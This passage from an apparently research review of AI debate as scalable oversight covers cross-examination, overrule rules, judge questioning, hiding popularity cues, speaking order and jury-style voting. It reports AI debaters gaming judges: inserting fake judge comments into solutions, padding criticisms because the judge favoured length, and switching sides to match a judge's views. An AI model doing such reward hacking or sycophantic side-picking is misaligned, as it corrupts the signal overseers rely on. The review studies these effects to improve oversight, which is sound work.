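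The closest existing work studies cross-examination without a debate judge. In *LM vs LM* (2023), one language model questions another about a factual claim and then decides whether the claim is correct. The examiners asked six or seven questions on average and reworded the original question in about 60% of a sample of 96 examinations. They reached no clear decision on 9% to 15% of claims. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) presents a system that reads a model's explanation, writes yes/no follow-up questions, and works out in advance how a consistent model would answer. Both papers suggest that AI debaters could search for contradictions automatically, but neither tests whether a contradiction changes the mind of someone who already favours the debater being questioned.

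Another result suggests later exchanges may add little. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a 2026 study with AI judges, most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and removing the rebuttals barely changed the judges' accuracy scores. But ordinary rebuttals let a debater change what an earlier claim meant, which cross-examination is supposed to prevent.

### Letting a debater overrule the judge

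Even if cross-examination works perfectly and narrows a debate to one small question, the judge may get that question wrong because of a false belief. In 2025 Irving, by then at UK AISI, proposed a rule for this situation. It assumes that judges are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, but the developers don't know which ones.

Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may overrule the judge on some questions, as long as they make up no more than ε of all questions. Formally, let μ (mu) be the distribution of questions, meaning how often each one comes up. Bob chooses a function R that gives 1 for the questions he wants to overrule and 0 for the rest, subject to

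Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε, for a question x drawn from μ.

Whenever the debate depends on the judge's answer to a question with R(x) = 1, Bob can replace that answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, Alice wins only if her claim has an argument that still holds no matter which ε fraction of the questions is answered wrongly.

Suppose there are 100 equally common questions and ε is 3%, so Bob can overrule the judge on three. Here is what happens to three claims:

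| Alice's claim | Support for it | Overruled answers Bob needs | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | One argument, based on a false belief the judge shares | 1 | Bob |
| True | One argument | 1 | Bob |
| True | Four arguments, each sufficient and based on different questions | 4 | Alice |

If the judge is wrong on no more than three questions, a false claim can't win. Bob can overrule the judge on those questions and put in the right answers, which leaves Alice without a sound argument. Bob has to know where the judge is mistaken, but the developers don't have to. But true claims with only one line of support also lose, so a win for Bob doesn't show that the claim is false.

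With a realistic number of questions, R would be far too long to write down. Irving's solution reuses the copying device from cross-examination. At the start of the debate, the system saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff. For each question that comes up, a fresh copy of Cliff decides whether Bob may overrule the judge. Cliff doesn't know how the debate has gone, so Bob can't choose which answers to overrule after seeing which ones hurt his case. The system tests Cliff on a random sample of questions from μ to check that he stays within the limit. Alice can predict Cliff's decisions and choose an argument that avoids the questions on which he would let Bob overrule the judge. The scheme's main weakness is that Cliff must, in effect, have thought through a huge number of questions in advance.

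Choosing ε is difficult. One reader asked how an experiment could measure it, since nobody has correct answers to many of the questions that matter. One suggestion in the reply was to give some questions to larger teams with more expertise and time, and use their answers to estimate how often ordinary judges are wrong. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little. This would find the largest ε that still allows useful progress, but that value may be smaller than the judges' real error rate.

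The same reader pointed out that a single topic is a tiny part of all questions. Suppose there are a million equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule the judge on 10,000. If only 500 of the million concern vaccines, he can overrule the judge on all of them, and Alice can never use the judge's answers to prove anything about vaccines. The rule would then protect against a judge who is wrong about vaccines in general, but only by making debates about vaccines useless for establishing the truth.

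Which questions count towards ε also matters. Judges might be wrong on only 1% of the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters ask different ones and could learn to steer debates towards that 1%, much as the liars in the 2018 digit game did best with 8s and 9s. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns of a similar effect in AI-written research, where training pressure concentrates mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

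Developers could instead run debates and measure ε on the questions that trained debaters bring to the judge. They would then have to assume that judges are nearly always right on questions that a dishonest debater has helped to choose. If judges were wrong on 20% of these questions, ε would have to be at least 20%, and a true claim would need enough independent support to survive losing any fifth of the judge's answers.

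## Judges who ask questions or look up evidence

Under cross-examination, the debaters choose the questions, so they have to guess what the judge needs to know. Judges who can question the debaters or look things up depend less on that guess. A judge who thinks supersonic airliners never existed might dismiss a debate about American policy on them, and neither debater would know why. If that judge can ask whether any such aircraft ever carried passengers, the honest debater can name Concorde, and the judge can confirm it with a quick search.

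But this only works if the judge thinks to ask. A judge who is sure the aircraft never existed has little reason to check, and may use their questions on something else.

### Questions that cannot expose an error

*Argumentative Experience* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier research which found that people who use search engines tend to choose results that match their views and spend longer on them. Sharma and colleagues found that people searched in a more biased way with a conversational AI system than with an ordinary search engine. The wording of a question can also affect the reply. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) reports that the accuracy of language models' answers changed a lot when the same question was slanted in different ways.

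A question can protect a false belief even if its wording is neutral and the reply is true. Take the earlier example of Frontier, the first public exascale computer, which the false statement calls the first public petascale computer (a thousand times slower). A judge who believes the false statement could ask either of these sets of questions:

| Question | True reply | Could the false statement still be true? |
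|---|---|---|
| **Set 1** | | |
| Can Frontier do a million billion calculations per second? | Yes | Yes |
| Was it the fastest computer in the world in 2022? | Yes | Yes |
| Have exascale projects run into delays? | Yes | Yes |
| **Set 2** | | |
| Had any earlier computer reached petascale? | Yes, Roadrunner in 2008 | No |
| How fast was Frontier in its official speed test? | About 1.1 billion billion calculations per second | No |

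The replies to the first set of questions would be the same whichever statement was true, so they should not change the judge's mind. But they all fit what the judge already thinks, so the judge can easily mistake them for support. Suppose the judge starts out 60% sure of the false statement, asks three sensible questions and gets an honest "yes" to each. If they treat each "yes" as favouring the false statement by 1.5 to 1, they end up 84% sure of it.

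Debate offers some protection, because the honest debater can point out when a reply fits both answers. Someone using a search engine has nobody to point this out. But a question shows both debaters what the judge is thinking, and the dishonest one can use that too.

### Questioning debaters about a hidden story

The main experiment on judges' questions is in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). It used the same kind of reading task as Michael and colleagues, with stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo that wrote 16 versions of each argument and used the one they rated most persuasive. A tool marked quotations as verified if they matched the story word for word.

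In static debate, judges read a finished three-round debate and then chose an answer. In interactive debate, they could also comment or ask questions between rounds, which gave them two chances to steer the discussion. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their verdicts best. These judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions, including verdicts on consultancies.

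In a study by Khan and colleagues, human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, whether or not they could question the debaters. The researchers found this surprising, because questions should let judges direct a debate towards whatever they are most unsure about. AI judges also did no better when they could ask questions. In a larger test on 400 items, their accuracy fell slightly when GPT-4-Turbo questioned the debaters.

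The human result does not rule out a small effect. The published error rates imply roughly 490 debates. If about half were interactive, the study could easily have missed a real difference of 5 points in either direction.

The judges' mistakes may explain why questions helped so little. In 67% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often missing one that would have settled the matter. A judge who hasn't read the story doesn't know that a better quotation exists, so they can't ask for it. Questions also fell short in consultancy, where the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant in 74% of the wrong verdicts.

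A judge with a false belief about the real world, by contrast, may know exactly which claim they find hard to accept, and a debater could answer that objection if the judge raised it. The story task could hardly test this, because the judges had few prior beliefs to confirm. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, not far above chance. Khan and colleagues attributed 5% of the wrong debate verdicts, or about three, to a false intuition or prior belief.

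Other debate experiments don't isolate the effect of letting judges ask questions. All the judges in Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 study could question the debaters, so there was no comparison group that couldn't. In Carro and colleagues' protocols, the judge exchanges statements with the consultant but has no turn in the debate, so consultancy and debate differ in the number of advisers as well as in whether the judge can speak.

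### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Other evidence comes from people who questioned a single AI system. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a language model answered hard questions better than people alone or the model alone. The researchers thought participants' questioning helped, such as asking for specific facts or cross-examining the model about its answer.

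Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on a test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model, but not in a task about long stories.

People probably asked more questions when a problem was hard, so this result doesn't show that asking made them less accurate. But it suggests a simpler explanation for the original success, which is that people may have answered the problems they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

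Suppose there are 100 questions with two possible answers each. A person knows 30 answers and guesses the rest, for a total of 65 right. A model gets 70 right, and it is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and the ones they don't. If the person answers the 30 they know and defers to the model on the other 70, together they get 30 + 49 = 79 right. That is more than either gets alone, even though the person never evaluated anything the model said.

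| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 70 right | 98 right |
| Person alone | 65 right | 65 right |
| Person answers what they know and defers on the rest | 79 right | 98 right |
| Model's mistakes that the person corrects | 9 of 30 | 0 of 2 |

The strategy stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows. The model then makes mistakes only on questions where the person defers, so the person corrects none of them. A dishonest model can lie about anything the person doesn't know, and the person will accept the lie. Scalable oversight is meant for exactly these questions, so an experiment in which people succeed by deferring gives little evidence about whether they could supervise a more capable system.

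### Talking to the model

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on questions that few participants could answer from memory. The topics were contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Both experiments tested simple protocols, with no debate over several rounds.

In the preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four questions after an open-ended conversation with GPT-3.5. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand. The instructions suggested ways to test the model, such as asking about each answer separately in a fresh conversation. Half the participants also read a model-written argument for each answer before they began.

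People were right 55% of the time before talking to the model. Afterwards, those who had only talked to the model were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model itself (75%). Those who had also read both arguments were right 73% of the time. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much their accuracy improved.

The arguments did make people less inclined to defer. On average, the conversation multiplied people's odds on the model's original answer by about five without the arguments and about three with them. Someone who began at 50% would therefore end at 83% without the arguments and 74% with them. People who had read both arguments were also more accurate when the model's original answer was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that analysis. Their Brier scores were worse overall, probably because trusting a model that is right three times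 out of four usually helps.

The conversations show that questions can expose errors. Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had originally got wrong, and 72 answered it correctly. In 20 of these cases, the model had changed its answer and argued for the right one. In 40, the participant had drawn out a contradiction, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. So questioning worked in about a fifth of the cases where it was needed. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would be less useful against a model that lies consistently or sincerely holds a consistent false belief.

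### Searching the web

For the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. Participants gave a probability for each answer, saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave new probabilities. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, and gave final probabilities. The instructions described GPT-4's answers as "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and 75% of them were right.

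Half the participants also received six questions to guide their research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its own answer. This made no significant difference:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer, research questions and online research | 73% |
| Online research without GPT-4's answer (10 people) | 73% |

Each participant did about 16 hours of research, at 20 minutes per question, and would have scored slightly higher by accepting every answer GPT-4 gave. The guidance seemed to hurt the 67 people in the first wave, who scored 72% with it and 74% without it. That gap disappeared among the 39 people in the second wave, who received a bonus for each correct answer.

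In both groups, the online research on average made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when that answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research did help them somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones.

A person who searches and finds no problem can reasonably become somewhat more confident in the answer. Suppose research exposes 40% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. A person who starts out 75% sure of GPT-4's answer and finds nothing against it should become 83% sure. But when the answer is wrong, they would find the error 40% of the time and drop to zero, so their average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to 50%. In the experiment it rose, so people were treating weak or irrelevant evidence as support.

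Their explanations are consistent with this. Several said they became surer that the AI was right because they had found nothing to contradict it. One admitted understanding too little of a legal question to reach a view, and leaned towards the AI because it was usually correct.

The research questions often had the same problem as the first set of questions about Frontier. In one example, participants had to choose between two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The translations differed in a single word, "klaku" or "krixa", but two of GPT-4's six research questions were about wording that both shared. A participant who looked it up would have confirmed part of GPT-4's reasoning and learned nothing about which translation was right. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the research questions were likely to lead a non-expert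 towards the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues interpret the rise in confidence as confirmation bias, treating GPT-4's answer as the prior belief. That is plausible, but online sources may also have been misleading on those 12 questions, so people could have gone wrong even without first seeing an AI's answer. The ten people who worked without GPT-4 are too few to settle this, and they were not part of the random assignment. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing GPT-4's answers may have brought the scores of both strong and weak participants closer to GPT-4's own accuracy.

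### Persona debates and two-sided search

Shi and colleagues tested whether a debate would give people a more balanced view than a search tool. They had 40 participants explore eight topics, such as whether abortion should be legal and whether schools should ban TikTok. For four topics, participants read a round-table debate between characters played by GPT-4, each with a different profession. They could edit or replace the characters and ask for more rounds. For the other four, they used a search engine that lists arguments for and against side by side. An eye tracker recorded how long they looked at arguments on each side.

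The debates did not draw more attention to opposing views than the search engine did, or move people further from their initial opinions. People who scored high on a questionnaire measuring a general tendency towards confirmation bias looked less at opposing arguments overall, but the debates seemed to make this difference smaller. The debates worked less well on topics that participants knew more about. In interviews, some of these participants said they lost interest when later rounds added little of value.

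The search engine was a demanding comparison because it already showed both sides. An ordinary search engine, where people write slanted queries and choose which results to open, might have done worse. Longer looking times are also hard to interpret for a judge, since Edwards and Smith found that people spend longer on arguments they disagree with partly to refute them. The topics had no agreed answers, so Shi and colleagues counted any move away from an initial opinion as a reduction in bias, but in a debate with a right answer, half of such moves could be away from that answer.

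### Testing questions on strong beliefs

None of these experiments shows whether questioning helps a debate judge who is confidently wrong. To find out, researchers would need questions that have known answers but that many people confidently get wrong. They would record each judge's answer and confidence, then randomly assign judges either to only read a debate or to read it and question the debaters.

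Judges who ask questions get more to read and also control the topic. To separate these effects, a third group should read debates that contain another judge's questions. Some would get questions from a judge who shared their belief, and others from one who disagreed. If judges corrected more of their mistakes after reading questions from someone who disagreed than after asking their own, developers could keep the questions but let someone else write them. The researchers could also have people who don't know the judge's belief mark which questions could be used to distinguish the two answers.

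A study of online research should have some judges search before they learn which answer the AI favours and others search afterwards. This would show whether knowing the AI's answer causes the one-sided reading that Recchia and colleagues suspect. They also recommend testing whether extra time helps or harms judges whose prior belief is wrong.

Such a test would have to be large. In the COVID-19 debates, about a third of the confidently wrong judges corrected themselves. To reliably detect an increase in that share from 33% to 43%, researchers would need about 370 confidently wrong judges in each group. The COVID-19 experiment had only 69 debate sessions with such judges.

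## Hiding which side is popular, and hiding the judge's view from the debaters

The people who checked GPT-4's answers online knew which answer it had chosen, and their research made them more confident in that answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues write that a judge would ideally have no prior opinion and not know which side of a debate the AI favours. Developers could also avoid telling judges which answer most people, experts or other judges prefer, and avoid telling debaters the judge's own view, so that neither debater can tailor a case to it.

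### Popularity as a second prior

Suppose that on some type of question the popular answer is right 70% of the time. An undecided judge who learns which answer is popular should then be 70% sure of it (odds of 7 to 3) before reading any arguments. If the debate favours the unpopular answer by 2 to 1, the judge ends up 46% sure of that answer and votes against it. The arguments alone would have made the judge 67% sure of the unpopular answer.

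This judge has weighed everything correctly, but the verdict now partly reflects an opinion poll. Judges can also count popularity twice. A judge who is 70% sure because they read the same newspapers as everyone else learns little from a poll, but if they treat it as fresh evidence, they become 84% sure.

Hiding the poll removes the 7-to-3 evidence, which can make a single judge less accurate. But showing the poll to several judges can make them all err on the same questions. Suppose each judge would be right 65% of the time from the debate alone, and their errors are independent. A judge who also knows the popular answer does best to follow it every time, because that answer is right 70% of the time. Five such judges would all give the same verdict, and they would all be wrong on 30% of questions.

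| What happens | One judge is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|
| Judges see the debate and the poll | 70% | 70% |
| Judges see only the debate | 65% | 76% |
| Judges see only the debate, and developers add the poll afterwards | 70% | 79% |

In the last row, developers count the poll as slightly more than one judge's vote, so it can overturn a 3–2 majority but not a 4–1 majority. Real judges of the same debate tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the gain from five of them would be smaller. Still, developers can hide the poll from the judges without discarding it.

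Hiding which side is popular can't remove a popular belief that the judge already shares. If most people think supersonic airliners never existed, most judges will think so too, even if they never see a poll. Judges may also guess what developers are hiding, including which answer the AI favours.

The debaters can also reveal which answer is popular. One may say that most doctors agree with their side, which can be a good argument on a medical question. A rule against such statements would hide this cue but would also stop an honest debater from citing a real scientific consensus.

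### AI judges told what a majority thinks

No published debate experiment appears to have shown a popularity cue to some judges and hidden it from others. The closest evidence comes from AI judges that compared written answers without a debate.

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, had 16 models compare pairs of answers after reading an invented statistic, such as that 85% of people believed one of the answers was better. They calculated that random choices would agree with the statistic 25% of the time. Ten models agreed with it more than 70% of the time, and human raters 47%. GPT-4 never agreed with it, so it may have treated the claim as a reason to choose the other answer. These scores measure agreement, so they don't show how many verdicts the statistic changed.

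Later experiments compared verdicts with and without the claim. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, told five models that a majority favoured a wrong answer. On four sets of questions about which of two responses people preferred, average accuracy fell by 17 to 38 points. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, fell from 73% to 37% on one of them. Its written reasoning often began with an independent assessment, then mentioned the claimed majority and shifted to criteria that fit it. On four sets of factual questions, however, average accuracy fell by no more than 4 points.

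The difference may arise partly because popularity is more relevant to preferences than to facts. If the question is which response people prefer, a claim that 90% prefer one of them nearly answers it, so a judge who believes the claim is hardly irrational. The factual questions also had ten options instead of two, which could explain some of the difference. Debate questions resemble the factual ones in having right answers, but the models could often work out the factual answers by themselves. A debate judge usually can't do that, and may rely more on the poll.

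Newer models seem less suggestible. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, told AI judges that 60% to 90% of people preferred the worse of two responses. They also sent each original prompt twice to measure how many verdicts changed by chance. In five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the claim changed only 1 to 6 verdicts per 100 beyond chance. In one reply, Claude Sonnet 5.5 dismissed the claim because popularity doesn't measure accuracy.

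But the same study found much larger effects in some typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that gives each option a probability without writing an explanation. Across eight of them, the claim changed 3 to 27 verdicts per 100 beyond chance. Two of the most affected, at 26 and 27, were built on Qwen3.8-27B, for which the figure was only 6 when it judged in the ordinary way. The experiment can't show whether the extra training or the missing explanation caused the difference.

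Most of the misleading cues in that study, including claimed majorities, mainly changed verdicts that the typed decision models had been unsure of. Across those cues, 30% of verdicts changed when the model had given its choice a probability below 60%, compared with 3% when the probability was above 90%. If debate judges behave similarly, a popularity cue would be most likely to change the verdict after a close debate. A cue can also shift the probability without changing the verdict, which would still affect training if developers rewarded debaters based on the judge's probabilities.

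Apparent expert support can make AI judges more or less likely to choose a response. When Lukassen and colleagues added an invented citation to a response, all five 2026 language models chose that response less often, by 14 to 39 percentage points. Some of the citations were implausible, so this may have been sensible. Wang and colleagues found the opposite effect on factual questions, where false claims of expert support for a wrong answer lowered average accuracy by 11 to 17 points. Developers therefore can't correct for such a cue by assuming that it always makes judges favour a response.

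### When people see what others think

Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, asked 144 students to estimate figures about geography and crime several times in a row. When students saw information about the others' estimates between rounds, their estimates became more alike and they became more confident, but the group as a whole did not become more accurate. The students gave numbers instead of choosing a side in a debate, but the study shows how sharing opinions can make people agree without bringing them closer to the truth.

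Forensic scientists use a procedure called sequential unmasking, which delays such information rather than withholding it permanently. An analyst records the features of crime scene evidence before seeing the suspect's sample or other details that could suggest a result. A debate judge could likewise record a verdict, then learn which answer is popular and give a second verdict. Comparing the two would show how much learning the popular answer moved the judge, and developers could train on the first.

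To measure the effect in debate, researchers could show the same debates to three randomly assigned groups. One group would see no poll, another would see a poll favouring the true answer, and the third would see a poll favouring the false answer. Suppose the poll favouring the true answer raised accuracy by 6 points and the one favouring the false answer lowered it by 14. If the popular answer is right 70% of the time, these effects cancel out on average, because 0.7 × 6 = 0.3 × 14. At that rate, hiding polls would raise overall accuracy only if polls favouring the false answer lowered accuracy by more than 7/3 times as much as polls favouring the true answer raised it. Even if the ratio were lower, developers might prefer to hide polls, since popular mistakes are the ones dishonest debaters can exploit.

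### Debaters who know the judge's view

A debater who knows what the judge believes can choose arguments that fit those beliefs. If debaters may also choose which answer to defend, as in the original 2018 proposal, they can pick the one the judge favours.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested this choice with o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They started with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. They asked the models each question repeatedly and in different words, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently.

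For each question, the researchers then described a judge who would probably disagree with the model. A model that had put duty above retribution, for example, might face a vindictive judge. The model had to choose a side, knowing that it had to persuade this judge. All four models often abandoned their own view for the judge's, but they rarely changed sides without a description of the judge. Facing an opponent did not reliably reduce this switching. The two OpenAI models switched more often in debate, while Claude and Gemini switched more often in consultancy.

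This shows what the debaters chose, but not whether hiding the judge's view leads to better verdicts. The model that judged the debates, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to be objective and did not play the person described to the debaters. The researchers ran no debates without this description, and they couldn't measure accuracy because there were no agreed answers.

All four models also won more often when they defended what they believed. A model that switches to the judge's side may therefore give up the side it argues best. If models' beliefs are usually true, hiding the judge's view could help the correct side win, because more debaters would argue for what they believe.

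But the models may have won more often because the judge shared their beliefs. When different debaters argued over the same question, the judge picked the same answer about 85% of the time, and Carro and colleagues think its own opinion substantially influenced its choices. They measured the debaters' opinions but not the judge's. If the judge mostly agreed with the debaters, a model defending its own belief was usually defending the judge's too.

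Another of their results fits this explanation. They asked a different model, GPT-5-chat, to compare individual arguments without telling it what the debater believed. It rated arguments against the debater's own belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported, even though arguments that matched the debater's belief won more debates.

Hiding the judge's view can also make it harder for an honest debater to address the judge's actual misunderstanding. In the supersonic example, an honest debater who knew the judge's view would begin by showing that the airliners existed. Rahman and colleagues' AI judges with COVID-19 personas were about equally accurate whether or not the debaters had a description of the persona, but those debaters could not choose the side that suited the judge.

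Carro and colleagues hid the judge's belief from the debaters in all their later technology experiments, so those results don't show what effect hiding it had.

### What debaters can learn from many verdicts

Even if debaters never learn what an individual judge thinks, training can teach them what judges usually think. Suppose a debater wins 60% of debates when defending the answer the judge already believes, and 40% when opposing it. If the debater knows each judge's view and can choose a side, it can win 60% of the time. Now suppose the developers hide the judges' views, but 80% of the judges believe the same answer. By always defending that answer, the debater still wins 56% of the time:

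0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%

Hiding the judges' views has removed only 4 points of a 10-point advantage over an even contest. In general, if a share *s* of judges hold the more common belief, the debater keeps a fraction 2*s* − 1 of the advantage, which is zero when judges are evenly split and close to one when nearly all of them agree. Concealment therefore works worst against widely shared false beliefs. Developers could choose equal numbers of judges from each side, but only if they can find enough people who hold the less common belief.

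If popular answers win more often, training rewards debaters for choosing them, even if the debaters know nothing about the judges and never work out the strategy themselves. A judge's weaknesses are even easier to learn when the same AI model judges every debate.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) saw a debater find a judge's weakness in this way. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on maths problems, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that stayed the same throughout. The model played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who criticised it. The judge voted eight times on each debate. Alice's reward was the share of votes that accepted her answer, and Bob's was the rest.

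In early runs without a word limit, Bob's criticisms grew much longer and he soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer texts. In later runs, telling Bob to act as an honest broker, who confirms correct solutions and objects only to real flaws, did not stop him from becoming adversarial and picking at ambiguities, since his reward was higher when the judge rejected Alice's answer. Kenton and colleagues think hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

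They penalised criticisms that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. With these limits, debate did better than training Alice against the judge with no opponent. Without Bob as her opponent, Alice learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic into her solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge stayed about as good at recognising correct answers for much longer, and Alice kept her accuracy.

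| Training method | Alice's highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate with word limits | 74.7% |
| Reward from the answer key | 77.3% |

However, the limits may not leave Bob enough room to explain a subtle mistake, and a judge with a strong prior belief may need a longer explanation before changing their mind.

Bob learned to exploit the judge's preference for length, which affected every debate and so gave him many chances to discover it. A judge's false belief about a particular question, such as one about supersonic airliners, would affect only a few debates and would probably take longer to discover. It would also be harder to guard against. Developers can limit length once they see that the judge favours it, but to stop debaters from exploiting a false belief, they first have to know that it is false.

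Researchers can test whether concealment works by using questions with known answers that people commonly get wrong. If debaters choose the common mistake more often as training continues, even though nobody shows them the judges' views, concealment has failed. A separate set of questions, about facts few people have an opinion on, would help show whether the debaters are following judges' beliefs or becoming less accurate.

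### Speaking order

Speaking order is another cue that can affect a verdict, but developers can balance it by swapping the sides. In the 2025 experiment on moral dilemmas, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models when the debaters took turns, a format that let the second speaker answer the first in every round and have the last word. The human judges in the detective debates described above favoured the first speaker, so one fixed correction won't work for every judge and format.

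The alternative is a simultaneous debate, in which both sides write each round without seeing the other's text for that round. Developers can then show the same arguments in either order, as Carro and colleagues did for each of their 100 technology questions. When debaters take turns, swapping the texts would put replies before the arguments they answer, so developers have to run the debate again with the other side going first.

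Telling AI judges to ignore the order of the responses is not enough. Lukassen and colleagues gave that instruction to every model they tested, yet swapping two responses still changed 21 verdicts per 100 beyond chance for GPT-4o and 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. It changed 8 to 24 for the typed decision models and at most 6 for the five language models from 2026. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that MiniMax-M2.7, one of the strongest judges tested, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped.

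An AI judge can read a debate in both orders, and averaging its two probabilities cancels any constant preference for the first or second speaker. In the typed decision models, this doubled the compute and changed accuracy by −0.2 to +3.8 points. A person who has read a debate once can't judge it afresh in the other order, so developers would have to show each order to half the judges. This cancels the order effect on average, but an individual judge may still choose the wrong answer because of who spoke first.

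## Combining several judges by vote

One judge may misread a sentence or favour whoever spoke first, but another judge of the same debate will often make a different mistake. In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested, as one possible remedy for belief bias, that a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges may be better than one judge's verdict. This depends on how often each judge is right and whether the judges make the same mistakes.

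### The jury theorem

The arithmetic comes from the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose three judges decide independently and each is right with probability *p*. The majority is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways:

P(majority is right) = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.6, this is 0.216 + 0.432, or 64.8%. For a larger panel, the majority's accuracy is the sum of the probabilities of all outcomes in which more than half the judges are right.

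| Each judge is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of seven is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.6% | 96.7% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 29.0% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 12.6% |

Voting moves accuracy further from 50%, in whichever direction it already leans. If judges are right only 40% of the time, as happens when most people share a false belief about a question, voting makes the verdict even less accurate.

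A good average can hide poor accuracy on debates that involve a popular false belief. Suppose a panel judges 100 debates, 30 of which involve such a belief. Each judge is right 30% of the time on those 30 and 80% of the time on the other 70.

| | 70 ordinary questions | 30 questions with a popular false belief | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 80% | 30% | 65% |
| Three judges | 89.6% | 21.6% | 69.2% |
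| Seven judges | 96.7% | 12.6% | 71.4% |

With seven judges instead of one, overall accuracy rises by 6 points, but a liar who defends the popular false belief wins 87% of the time, up from 70%. Debaters that choose their own answers, as in the 2018 game, would therefore learn more clearly from seven judges that defending popular false beliefs wins debates.

Voting can also amplify a debate's effect on accuracy. If a debate raises each judge's accuracy on a question from 40% to 60%, the accuracy of a seven-judge vote rises from 29% to 71%. But if the debate only raises each judge's accuracy from 30% to 45%, the liar wins more often against a panel than against one judge, so something other than voting must first raise each judge's accuracy above 50%.

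Voting is not always worthwhile even when judges' errors are scattered, because such errors tend to cancel out over many debates anyway. If developers can collect 300 verdicts from judges who are right 60% of the time, they could show 300 debates to one judge each, and the honest side would win about 180 to 120. They could instead show 100 debates to three judges each and decide by majority vote, and the honest side would win about 65 to 35. The honest side's lead is slightly bigger with single judges, relative to the chance variation in each total. Panels make more sense when a particular verdict matters, or when debates are scarcer than judges.

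Developers can also avoid the magnifying effect by rewarding debaters according to their share of the votes, as Kenton and colleagues did in the maths experiment described above. A debater whose lie convinces 60% of judges then gets 60% of the reward on average, however large the panel is, which is still more than the honest debater gets.

### Giving confident judges more weight

A simple majority vote counts every judge equally, however confident they are. Suppose Ana chooses the true answer with a confidence of 90 out of 100, while Ben and Carla choose the false one with 40 and 45. The false answer wins two to one, but if votes are weighted by confidence, the true answer wins 90 to 85.

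If confidence were an accurate probability, this method would give Ana too little weight. For independent judges, the best weight is the logarithm of the odds that the judge is right, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). That gives 2.20 to a judge who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 to one who is right 60% of the time, so the better judge should outvote five of the others. If votes count equally, the majority of one 90% judge and two 60% judges is right only 79% of the time, less often than the 90% judge alone.

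But a confident judge who is wrong can win by the same sum. If Ana holds the false belief, her 90 outweighs the votes of two hesitant judges who are right.

The psychologist Asher Koriat has argued that people's confidence in an answer follows how common the answer is rather than whether it is true. On most questions this does little harm, because the common answer is usually right. But when most people get a question wrong, they also tend to be more confident than those who get it right, so taking confidence into account adds to the majority's error. Carro and colleagues, who cite Koriat, accept that confidence can reflect an opinion's popularity but still consider it a useful proxy for accuracy.

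Weights can also reflect how a judge performs outside the debate being judged. AISI lists as open research questions whether to give less weight to a judge's less confident verdicts or to judges who are poorly calibrated overall. Irving and colleagues suggested giving more weight to better judges, whom a separate test might identify. They cited studies in which cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted belief bias, and people who could think of alternative versions of an argument's premises showed less of it. Nobody seems to have used such a test to weight votes on AI debates.

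### People regrouped into threes
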